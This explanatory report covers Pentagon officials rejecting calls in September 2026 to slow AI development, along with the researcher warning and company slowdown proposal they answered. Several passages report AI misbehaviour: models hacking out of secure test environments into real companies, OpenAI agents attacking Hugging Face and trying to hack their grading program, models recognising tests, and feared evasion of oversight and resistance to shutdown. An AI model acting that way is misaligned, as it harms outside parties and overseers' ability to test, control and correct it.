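# Pentagon officials reject calls to slow AI development (September 2026)

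## The officials, their offices and the events of September 2026

In September 2026 two senior officials of the United States Department of Defense publicly rejected calls to slow the development of artificial intelligence. On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, dismissed a viral warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit the AI company Anthropic. Coxon had written that people in the field believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That weekend the heads of several leading AI companies said they were willing to slow down and wanted the United States to coordinate with China on it. Michael rejected the idea of a slowdown treaty in a television interview on 14 September. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament" about nine days later,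 shortly before President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping of China.

Neither official had the power to grant or refuse what the companies were asking for, but their words still mattered. Fear of losing a military race to China is probably the best-known reason for not slowing down, and one would expect to hear the best-informed version of it from the Pentagon (the department's headquarters in Virginia, and a common name for the department itself). How far to trust that version depends partly on the two men's jobs.

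The department has two names. Trump made "Department of War" its secondary designation in an executive order of 5 September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that a formal change of name needs an act of Congress. Michael's position is therefore called Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering in the statute and Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering on the department's website.

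### Emil Michael

Michael has a law degree and made his career on the business side of technology companies. His official biography, the Department of War's *Emil Michael*, lists the quantum-computing firm D-Wave Systems, Tellme Networks and the ride-hailing company Uber. He was Uber's chief business officer from 2013 to 2017, led more than $20 billion of fundraising and helped start its self-driving car unit. He had earlier been a special assistant to the secretary of defense and then a member of the Defense Business Board, which advises the department on management. Trump nominated him on Inauguration Day in 2025. The Senate confirmed him by 54 votes to 43, according to ExecutiveGov's *Emil Michael Confirmed as DOD Under Secretary for Research & Engineering*, and he took office that May.

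The law requires the under secretary to have an extensive background in technology, science or engineering and experience managing complex technological programs. He advises the secretary and deputy secretary of defense, according to Michael's answers in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Emil Michael*. He also directs the department's research, development and prototyping, including the work of the Missile Defense Agency and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-shot research. In January 2026, the department placed several more bodies under him as chief technology officer, including the Defense Innovation Unit, its link to commercial technology firms. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* presents the change as a way to get technology to troops faster.

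Michael had helped to lead the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic over how the military could use the company's AI. The talks broke down earlier in 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a threat to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued in two courts, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Michael was therefore on the opposing side of a dispute with Anthropic when he answered Coxon, a former researcher there, in September. The dispute doesn't necessarily explain his answer, since Coxon was attacking Anthropic too.

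### Cameron Stanley

Stanley's title in September 2026 was Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. Press reports sometimes get it wrong, and the abbreviation CDAO adds to the confusion because it stands for both the officer and his office. Michael is the chief technology officer, and the chief information officer, who runs the department's networks, is another official. Stanley's second title, Senior Official for the Applied Artificial Intelligence Critical Technology Area, appears on a separate official page, the Department of War's *Cameron Stanley*.

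Unlike Michael, Stanley has spent nearly his whole career in defense. According to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of officials' ties to industry, he had a consulting job supporting DARPA in 2007, held several posts at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and led Project Maven from 2021 to 2022. Maven, which began in 2017, is the Pentagon's best-known effort to use AI in war. Stanley then spent two more years as a data chief on the intelligence side of the department before leaving for Amazon Web Services, where he helped US intelligence agencies move to Amazon's cloud. He returned to the Pentagon in January 2026 to take the CDAO post.

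Stanley "leads the acceleration" of the department's use of data, analytics and AI, according to his official biography (CDAO, *Cameron Stanley*). In practice, that means running platforms and getting people to use them. One is GenAI.mil, an internal site that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. Another is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders direct operations. His office gets the most advanced models from companies rather than training them itself.

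His office has also moved down the hierarchy. Its predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, dated from 2018 and sat under the chief information officer. In December 2021 the deputy secretary of defense replaced it with the CDAO, which reported directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 a later deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, placed the CDAO under Michael's post, a move the Congressional Research Service calls "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the old center, said that whatever the intent, the forces would conclude that AI was not a priority. Supporters of the move argued that putting research and deployment under one official would get new tools to the field sooner.

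The move put Stanley under Michael in the chain of command. Although both officials rejected a slowdown within two weeks, Stanley's agreement with his superior was to be expected, so the two statements were not independent judgements.

### What neither of them decides

Neither man regulates AI companies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order Trump signed in June 2026, gave the work on secure deployment of frontier models to the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security. The Pentagon does its share of this work through the director of the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, not through Michael's research office. Overall coordination belongs to the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who took on the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy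 chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

Neither man sets policy towards China. An agreement to slow AI would be a matter for the president, and on 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the American discussion "fear-mongering". Both statements appear in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026).

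The Pentagon can influence AI development only as a customer and as an adviser to the president. A company that loses defense work suffers for it, and a president whose own military technologists tell him that a slowdown means defeat will find it harder to agree to one. But even if Michael and Stanley had both supported slowing down, no laboratory would have been obliged to stop training models.

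### The terms of the argument

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Models lose the label as more capable ones replace them. Only a handful of companies make frontier models. According to the Revolving Door Project, Stanley counted four in a court declaration that were "currently capable of supporting national security applications", including Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

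*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. *Self-improving AI* does much of the work of building its own, more capable successors. The two ideas are separate, but people worry about them together because AI that speeds up AI research could bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to notice that something had gone wrong. Coxon combined them when he accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

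On 29 September, Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official documents and job titles, as announced in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The change makes the vocabulary harder to follow because, as Vincent notes, researchers and companies use the new term for hypothetical future systems, while official usage now includes chatbots that edit memos. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the term "more aspirational than accurate".

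Stanley's office became the Super Intelligence Office in November. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) carried the announcement, in which Stanley spoke of harnessing "sovereign Super Intelligence" for military superiority. Under the official definition, this is a plan to use AI, though someone who had read only Coxon's posts might take it for a plan to build what Coxon feared.

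A *slowdown* is a deliberate reduction in the pace at which more capable AI is developed, and a *pause* is a temporary stop. Either can be *unilateral*, with one country holding back while its rivals continue, or *mutual*, with the rivals holding back together. A mutual slowdown raises the problem of *verification*, which is how each party checks that the others are keeping their word. Inspectors might hope to do this by counting the chips and buildings that provide *compute*, the computing capacity companies need to train and run models.

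The most important distinction for the Pentagon is between slowing the development of AI and slowing its military use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop AI when they train more capable models, while a logistics officer who opens GenAI.mil is using it. The company leaders were asking to slow development. If that happened, the logistics officer would keep the account and the model behind it, and Stanley could continue signing up users. Likewise, the companies would go on training models even if the Pentagon switched off every AI tool it owns.

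In the long run, the military's use of AI is connected to AI development, because the Pentagon takes its best models from companies and slower development would mean a longer wait for better ones. That delay would be a drawback, and whether it would be dangerous depends on whether the Chinese military also has to wait. Still, use and development are easy to confuse. Graham (2026) published Stanley's comment on development directly under a headline about use, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

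The Pentagon had already rejected a pause under President Joe Biden. In the spring of 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, brought up the idea of "taking a knee for six months" at a public event that May and answered "No", as Demarest (2023) reported in *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*. In 2026 the request came from the people who run the laboratories.

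### The order of events

Coxon posted his warning on Tuesday 8 September. According to Huamani (2026) in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, Coxon had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Michael gave his speech on Thursday 10 September, before the companies had made a joint proposal. On Saturday, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Of Michael's two statements, only the interview of 14 September can count as a reply to the companies' plan.

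By the time Stanley spoke, Washington and Beijing had both dismissed the idea of slowing AI development, so he was repeating his government's existing position. On 22 September, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement was unlikely, though he saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks.

- 8 September: Jacob Coxon announces on the social platform X that he is leaving Anthropic, and warns of a race to superintelligence.
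- 10 September: Emil Michael dismisses the warning at a defense industry conference in Washington.
- 12 September: Dario Amodei calls for an industry-wide slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agree.
- 14 September: Michael rejects a slowdown treaty with China in a television interview; Trump and China's foreign ministry wave the idea away the same day.
- 23–24 September: Defense One publishes Cameron Stanley's remark that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".
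- 24 September: the date set for the meeting between Trump and Xi.
- 29 September: Trump orders federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".
- 13 November: the Pentagon renames Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office.

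## A researcher's warning and Emil Michael's reply

Jacob Coxon was 27 when he left Anthropic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美国防部高官公开驳斥AI“末日论”，称担忧源于对变革的恐惧* (2026), describes him as a British mathematics graduate of Cambridge and a core contributor to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns general abilities from a very large amount of text. He came to the subject of safety from a job making models more capable.

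He spent most of his three years in pretraining research at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic, partly because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to Huamani. He left after four months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and still holds OpenAI shares.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, dates the resignation post to Monday 7 September, but the copy that Harici reproduces is dated 9 September. X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID number. The ID in the link that Constantin (2026) gives in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* corresponds to 12:04 a.m. Universal Time on 9 September, which was 8:04 p.m. on Tuesday 8 September in Washington.

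### What Coxon argued

Coxon began with the race to self-improving superintelligence. Such systems, he wrote, would soon be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". He asked fellow researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". He thought anyone should be extraordinarily confident that no better path existed before trying to "speedrun" *alignment*, the field's word for getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

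A very capable AI system is useful if its goals are the right ones. It is dangerous if it has goals nobody chose, which in a weak system would only be a nuisance. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes researchers' fears that a powerful, misaligned system would evade oversight, copy itself, resist being shut down, and then attack infrastructure or develop biological weapons.

The claim that made headlines was that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Because this claim is about what people believe, it can be true even if the belief is false, and Coxon's colleagues could confirm it by saying that they hold that belief.

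Coxon thought people at OpenAI and Anthropic had different reasons for continuing to build something they thought might kill them. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, in his view, understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they have to build it first. Coxon thought a gamble of this size should not start in "a private company's Slack", meaning its office chat. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but never fake.

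He was more careful in interviews. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what a company under pressure to race would do later. He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of China" inside the industry helped people justify pushing ahead. According to Zeteo, he said on CNN that he feared the use of AI to "make itself more intelligent", not today's models.

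His requests were modest compared with his warning, and he did not propose a bill or name a project to stop. He mainly urged other researchers to stop keeping their heads down and to "call for different conditions". He thought that agreements between American laboratories on the pace of development had become more realistic, and that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

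### Who agreed and who objected

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same evening. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, putting the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that he thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. In another post, quoted by NDTV, he called the risk from current models low. He worried about self-improving AI, which he said was arriving faster than Anthropic had expected.

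Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction could come in the next few years and that senior employees tended to be the most concerned. Nolan reports his view that nobody yet knows how to align such systems reliably and that the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton, a third Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

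Paul Christiano's support is harder for a government official to dismiss. He once ran alignment work at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee the day after Coxon's posts. He wrote that if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) included his statement.

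These people did not all make the same prediction. Hubinger's figure covers the ten years to 2036, well past the end of the decade, so it does not support Coxon's date. Christiano gave no date, and his forecast depends on a condition that better research might remove. But the replies firmly establish Coxon's claim that senior people who work on this technology believe it could kill everyone.

Several journalists criticized Coxon's posts. Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without evidence of specific, correctable negligence, and expected "terrible policy" to follow. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, quotes both and largely agrees with them, though she thinks the posts may make it easier for other researchers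 to speak. Gizmodo's *The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All* disputed Coxon's claim that no other human activity is as dangerous, citing greenhouse gas emissions and a current war involving the country with the largest nuclear arsenal.

Other people suspected that such warnings were marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and saying its product might end the world also makes the product sound powerful. Coxon's forfeited shares count against that suspicion in his case, though he still has the OpenAI stock. The investor Azeem Azhar, quoted by SiliconANGLE, said that if Anthropic means it, the risk should appear in the company's share prospectus. That test is weaker than it sounds, because lawyers put nearly every conceivable risk into a prospectus.

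### The "doom loop"

Michael spoke on Thursday 10 September, at the appearance where he insisted that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. By then Coxon's post had more than 150 million views. Michael said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" of thinking "We're going to unemploy 40% of Americans, we're going to destroy humanity". He attributed the mood to fear of data centers and of change, "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet", according to Claims Journal.

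Some of this doesn't apply to Coxon at all. The posts that Huamani quotes at length mention neither jobs nor data centers. Forecasts about unemployment and extinction come from different people and rest on different evidence, and putting them side by side makes both sound like expressions of a general pessimism.

The larger problem is that explaining where a fear comes from doesn't show whether it is correct. A passenger may be terrified of flying because of a film he saw as a child, and the plane's wing may still be cracked. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy when someone dismisses a belief because of its origin. Michael's position also has an origin, since he has led the Pentagon's effort to adopt AI faster, and pointing that out doesn't refute him.

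The origin of a belief matters when someone offers the belief as evidence, as in "the experts are worried, so you should be." If the worry came from dread of change, it is not evidence about AI. So it matters whose fear Michael was explaining.

Lichtenberg makes a good case that the public has changed more than the argument has. He compares Coxon's audience with those of earlier resignations. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a nearly identical complaint, which drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, and his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about a million. In polls, opposition to data centers became the majority view in February and March 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey before Coxon's post, 64% of respondents said that building them rapidly was not a good thing.

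Lichtenberg also cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. Michael seems to mean something similar by a doom loop. But a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so neither the 150 million views nor Michael's explanation of them is evidence of whether Coxon is right.

Fear of change poorly explains the researchers' concern, because they chose to spend their working lives producing that change. They were also worried before there was a backlash to influence them. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10% chance when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel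 laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, left Google to speak about the risk in May 2023, before data centers became a political issue.

### How much the insiders' numbers are worth

Michael would have had a stronger argument if he had attacked the numbers. Hinton has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%, but he has also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Other estimates vary widely. Axios lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei for a catastrophic outcome. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks any figure is a wild guess but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". People also define "doom" differently, with some meaning literal extinction and others including the collapse of civilization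 or humanity's loss of control over society.

Forecasts of human extinction can't be judged by a track record, as weather forecasts can. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on hundreds of days and it rains on about a tenth of them, the forecasts were good. Nobody can build a similar record on extinction, and no one would survive to check a forecast that came true. The closest substitute is how well people have predicted the steps along the way, and some of those predictions have been embarrassingly wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

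The three worried researchers at Anthropic aren't three separate pieces of evidence, because they work in the same place and hear the same arguments. People who expect AI to become immensely powerful are also more likely to take a job at a company trying to build it, and the people who replied to Coxon were self-selected. The AI Impacts survey is better evidence because it reached a wider range of machine learning researchers. Its typical answer was lower than Hubinger's.

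Capacity's *Don’t listen to CEOs* (2026) reports that LeCun said in May, "Don't listen to CEOs," arguing that they stand to gain from "propping up the power of the products they sell". He considers extinction fears wrong and, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), "extremely destructive", partly because of their effect on teenagers. LeCun runs an AI company himself, so his warning about CEOs may also apply to him.

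Michael could have added that Hubinger and Coxon, who are raising the alarm, agree with him about current systems and see the danger in future ones. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, though it came out before OpenAI's models broke out of a test in the summer. On this view, there is still time to watch and respond to real problems, and it would be foolish to reorganize an industry around a number that the people who gave it call a gut feeling.

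This is a serious argument, and it shows that nobody should treat 10% as a measurement, but not that the risk is small. If researchers can't justify 10%, nobody can justify a figure close to zero by the same methods, and Michael offered no figure at all. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. Even if the risk were 1%, a tenth of Hubinger's number, few people would board an airliner at those odds.

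The warnings also include claims that don't depend on intuition. Coxon told Axios that models now know when they are being tested and think about it, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work. Marks wrote that models from more than one developer had hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies without being asked to. Hubinger wrote that his employer had no plan for aligning superintelligence. An official who thought the fears were overblown could have disputed any of these claims, but Michael's reported remarks about change and data centers don't address any of them.

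### What the free market can correct

Michael said the free market, along with industry-wide collaboration and engagement with the government, could mitigate harms like the ones Coxon described. Claims Journal paraphrases this in a single sentence and does not explain how it would work.

The familiar mechanism is customer choice. A company whose coding assistant deletes people's files will lose business to one whose assistant doesn't. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic similarly argue that their more powerful models also tend to be better at doing what users intend, so safety and capability sell together. This mechanism works only if the person harmed is the customer, notices the harm, traces it to the product, and survives to buy something else. Many of AI's faults meet those conditions, and Michael is probably right about them.

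Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction an *externality*. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed-off test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face was not the customer in that test, so it could not respond by cancelling a purchase. Pressure from customers is even less able to prevent misuse, because a terrorist who designs a pathogen with a model's help is the customer and has no reason to object.

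Courts can make the company pay some of these costs, but only up to what the company is worth. Suppose a firm valued at $2 trillion is considering a model with a 1% chance of doing $100 trillion of damage to strangers. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the firm can't lose more than $2 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $20 billion. If it expects the model to earn more than that, it profits on average. The numbers are invented, but the same gap exists whenever a disaster would do more damage than the company responsible is worth.

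Extinction is an unusual risk for a company because it would kill the shareholders too. An executive who believed there was a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone would seem to have every reason to stop. Coxon and Marks both explain that executives continue because each company thinks a less responsible rival would carry on without it. If that is true, a company that stops gives up its profits and hardly reduces the danger. Its rivals can reason the same way, and more competition makes the problem worse.

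People at AI companies had been saying the same thing. Two days before Coxon's posts, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that executives and researchers increasingly described a race they could not safely slow on their own. Doubts about the market also came from across the political spectrum. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that AI companies were in "a race to the bottom" in which the public bears the harm, citing mainly higher prices and lost jobs. Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026) argued that conservatives have long known that markets sometimes fail ordinary Americans.

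Still, the companies reacted when things went wrong. At a security conference in August, two OpenAI employees promised a public technical account of the July escape and said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, Fortune (2026) reports. Both also moved to pause training during their investigations, according to Nolan. A defender of Michael's view could fairly say that the companies were learning from small accidents, which is roughly how flying became safe.

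The slowdown was either brief or limited. Nolan also reports that OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model on 28 August that was significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. Nobody outside the company had a say in whether the problems behind the July escape were fixed by then. It is also hard to credit the market for the pauses, since both companies were preparing to sell shares and lawmakers were watching them. Learning from accidents also requires the early ones to be small, and Coxon fears that self-improving AI could make the first one too large to learn from.

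Michael was closer to Coxon on industry collaboration than he sounded. Coxon thought that "warning shots" such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American laboratories more viable, and those agreements would be a form of industry collaboration. Two days after Michael's speech, the heads of the leading companies said they were willing to make such an agreement.

In June, Michael called the weaponization of AI models concerning and said that companies had a responsibility to safeguard them, according to Stassis (2026) in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*. Later in the year, he joined Trump's "super intelligence" task force and vowed to use export controls and other executive tools to check AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs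 Don’t Cooperate*. Export controls stop companies from selling to willing buyers, so they are an odd choice for someone who expects the free market to correct problems.

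## The company leaders' slowdown proposal and Michael's case against a treaty

Support for a deliberate slowdown had been building inside the AI companies before Coxon resigned. In July 2026, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" a slowdown would need. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among them. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world had no tools for slowing down together.

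In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown. He had changed his mind since an earlier essay, which called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. Michael made a similar argument on television two days after the new essay appeared.

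Amodei gave two reasons for changing his position. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. The OpenAI agents involved had worked as a collective, some sacrificing themselves for the group's success, and had tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

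He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He doesn't defend a pause in 2023, since models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

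### What the companies promised

The plan has three parts, which Amodei says companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

| Part of the plan | Who would act | What they would do | Unilateral or mutual | Does China have to agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier company | Give outsiders employee-like access to check safety work and report incidents | Unilateral; Anthropic committed at once | No |
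| Democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democracies, with government support | Set common safety standards and limit the rate of "unchecked" progress | Mutual among the companies, unilateral towards China | No, but China's progress limits how far they can slow down |
| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Coordinate on pacing and verify compliance | Mutual | Yes |

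Anthropic's immediate commitment was to let outsiders watch, and it did not promise to train its models more slowly while its competitors carried on. A slowdown would come in the second part of the plan, once the companies had agreed to it.

Other companies replied briefly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and said his company would also admit outside evaluators (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). He added that pacing had been a primary topic inside OpenAI for weeks and promised more detail soon (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but did not commit xAI to anything. Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers.

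Amodei's outline of the three parts doesn't give a start date, an end date or a speed limit for development. His definition of pacing comes closest to a trigger, since it would let a company move on once it had taken adequate time over safety and the evaluators had confirmed it. People could easily disagree about what counts as adequate.

The companies also faced a legal problem, because antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit or delay production. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks. Governments would have to permit the talks but not join them. Constantin points out that the European Union cannot offer a comparable waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

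So the US government could block the slowdown by doing nothing. It might also be able to block it actively. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, an interview with two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, mention the view that the president could use antitrust provisions to stop the companies from coordinating. They also warn that if one major developer stayed outside the agreement, almost as much risk would remain as before.

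### A slowdown no longer than the lead

Amodei tried to answer the objection about China in advance. He wrote that any slowdown among American companies should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. He argued that a longer slowdown would let Chinese projects pull ahead, and that they could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes these passages to attack them.

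Under this plan, if American companies were eight months ahead, they could spend up to eight months on extra safety work without falling behind. After that, they would have to return to full speed unless China had agreed to slow down too. (A later section covers how far ahead they actually are.) A longer lead would allow more time for safety work, which is why an essay about slowing down also calls for tighter controls on China. Amodei wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from Chinese buyers, and to crack down on smuggling and on *distillation*, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one.

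It would be hard to keep a slowdown within the limits of a country's lead. Nobody can measure the lead exactly, and a country that uses all of it ends up level with its rival. An official who cares about military advantage would want to keep a margin, and might reasonably ask who decides when the lead has been used up.

Other critics thought the plan served Anthropic's interests too well. Berkowitz quotes the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in his own company. Shultz liked the evaluators but thought the founder of a technology company shouldn't make diplomatic recommendations, especially ones that inflame relations with China, whose help he needs. He also objected that Amodei had implied, without evidence, that people in China don't care about losing control of AI.

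### Michael's reply and China's

Michael answered on Fox News on Monday 14 September, arguing that a country that is ahead gains nothing from a treaty that slows it down. He called the hope of a grand deal at a single presidential visit "fantasyland" and pointed out that China had rejected Amodei's proposal.

All of this concerns the global part of the plan. A company can admit evaluators without a treaty, and American companies can agree on a common speed without Beijing's consent. Michael's point about leaders would also count against an agreement among American companies, perhaps more strongly, since the leader would be slowing down with no promise from its rival. Amodei's answer was the limit on how long the slowdown could last.

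Michael was broadly right about China. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, had spoken at a Monday briefing in Beijing, twelve hours ahead of Washington. In the same sentence as the much-quoted "fear-mongering", he also named "confrontation and vicious competition" as obstacles to sound AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He then called for open and inclusive AI development "for good and for all". In the remarks Xinhua carried, he did not mention evaluators, speed limits or a joint slowdown.

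*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) describes his words as a response to the chip restrictions and to Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". China's commerce ministry was blunter, calling the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), which takes the ministry's remark from the state-run newspaper Global Times, notes that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as though it were White House policy.

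Global Times also interviewed Chinese researchers about the plan. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, said that Amodei accepts that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation but is openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

The Chinese statements are therefore poor evidence of whether China would accept a treaty that binds both sides equally. China refused a package that included American chip controls, and it could object to those controls but still support a mutual slowdown. Michael took its refusal as a rejection of any slowdown.

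He may still be right. Beijing had not offered a slowdown on other terms, and Guo's "open and inclusive development" does not sound like one. Leicht and Singer also say that Beijing rejected slowing down. But Singer thinks the reaction probably reflected geopolitics more than a permanent stance, and that it may well change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. As one sign of official concern, Castillo and Chan mention that the head of China's main intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, had recently called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks.

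### Whether a leader can gain from a treaty

Michael's claim that a country in the lead has no reason to agree to a slowdown is plausible if all that matters is who comes first. But the researchers he was answering think that an accident with a very capable AI system could harm everyone, including the country that builds it first. If they are right, a leader that agrees to slow down gets some safety in return, because its rivals also slow down and become less dangerous.

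Whether a treaty shrinks the American lead depends on what it limits. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that American models score 100 on some scale of ability, Chinese models score 80, and both gain 10 points a month. China is two months behind. If a treaty sets a ceiling of 110, the Americans reach it in one month and the Chinese in three, and the lead is gone. If the treaty instead halves both countries' speed, the gap stays at 20 points, but China needs four months to gain those points, so the American lead measured in time doubles.

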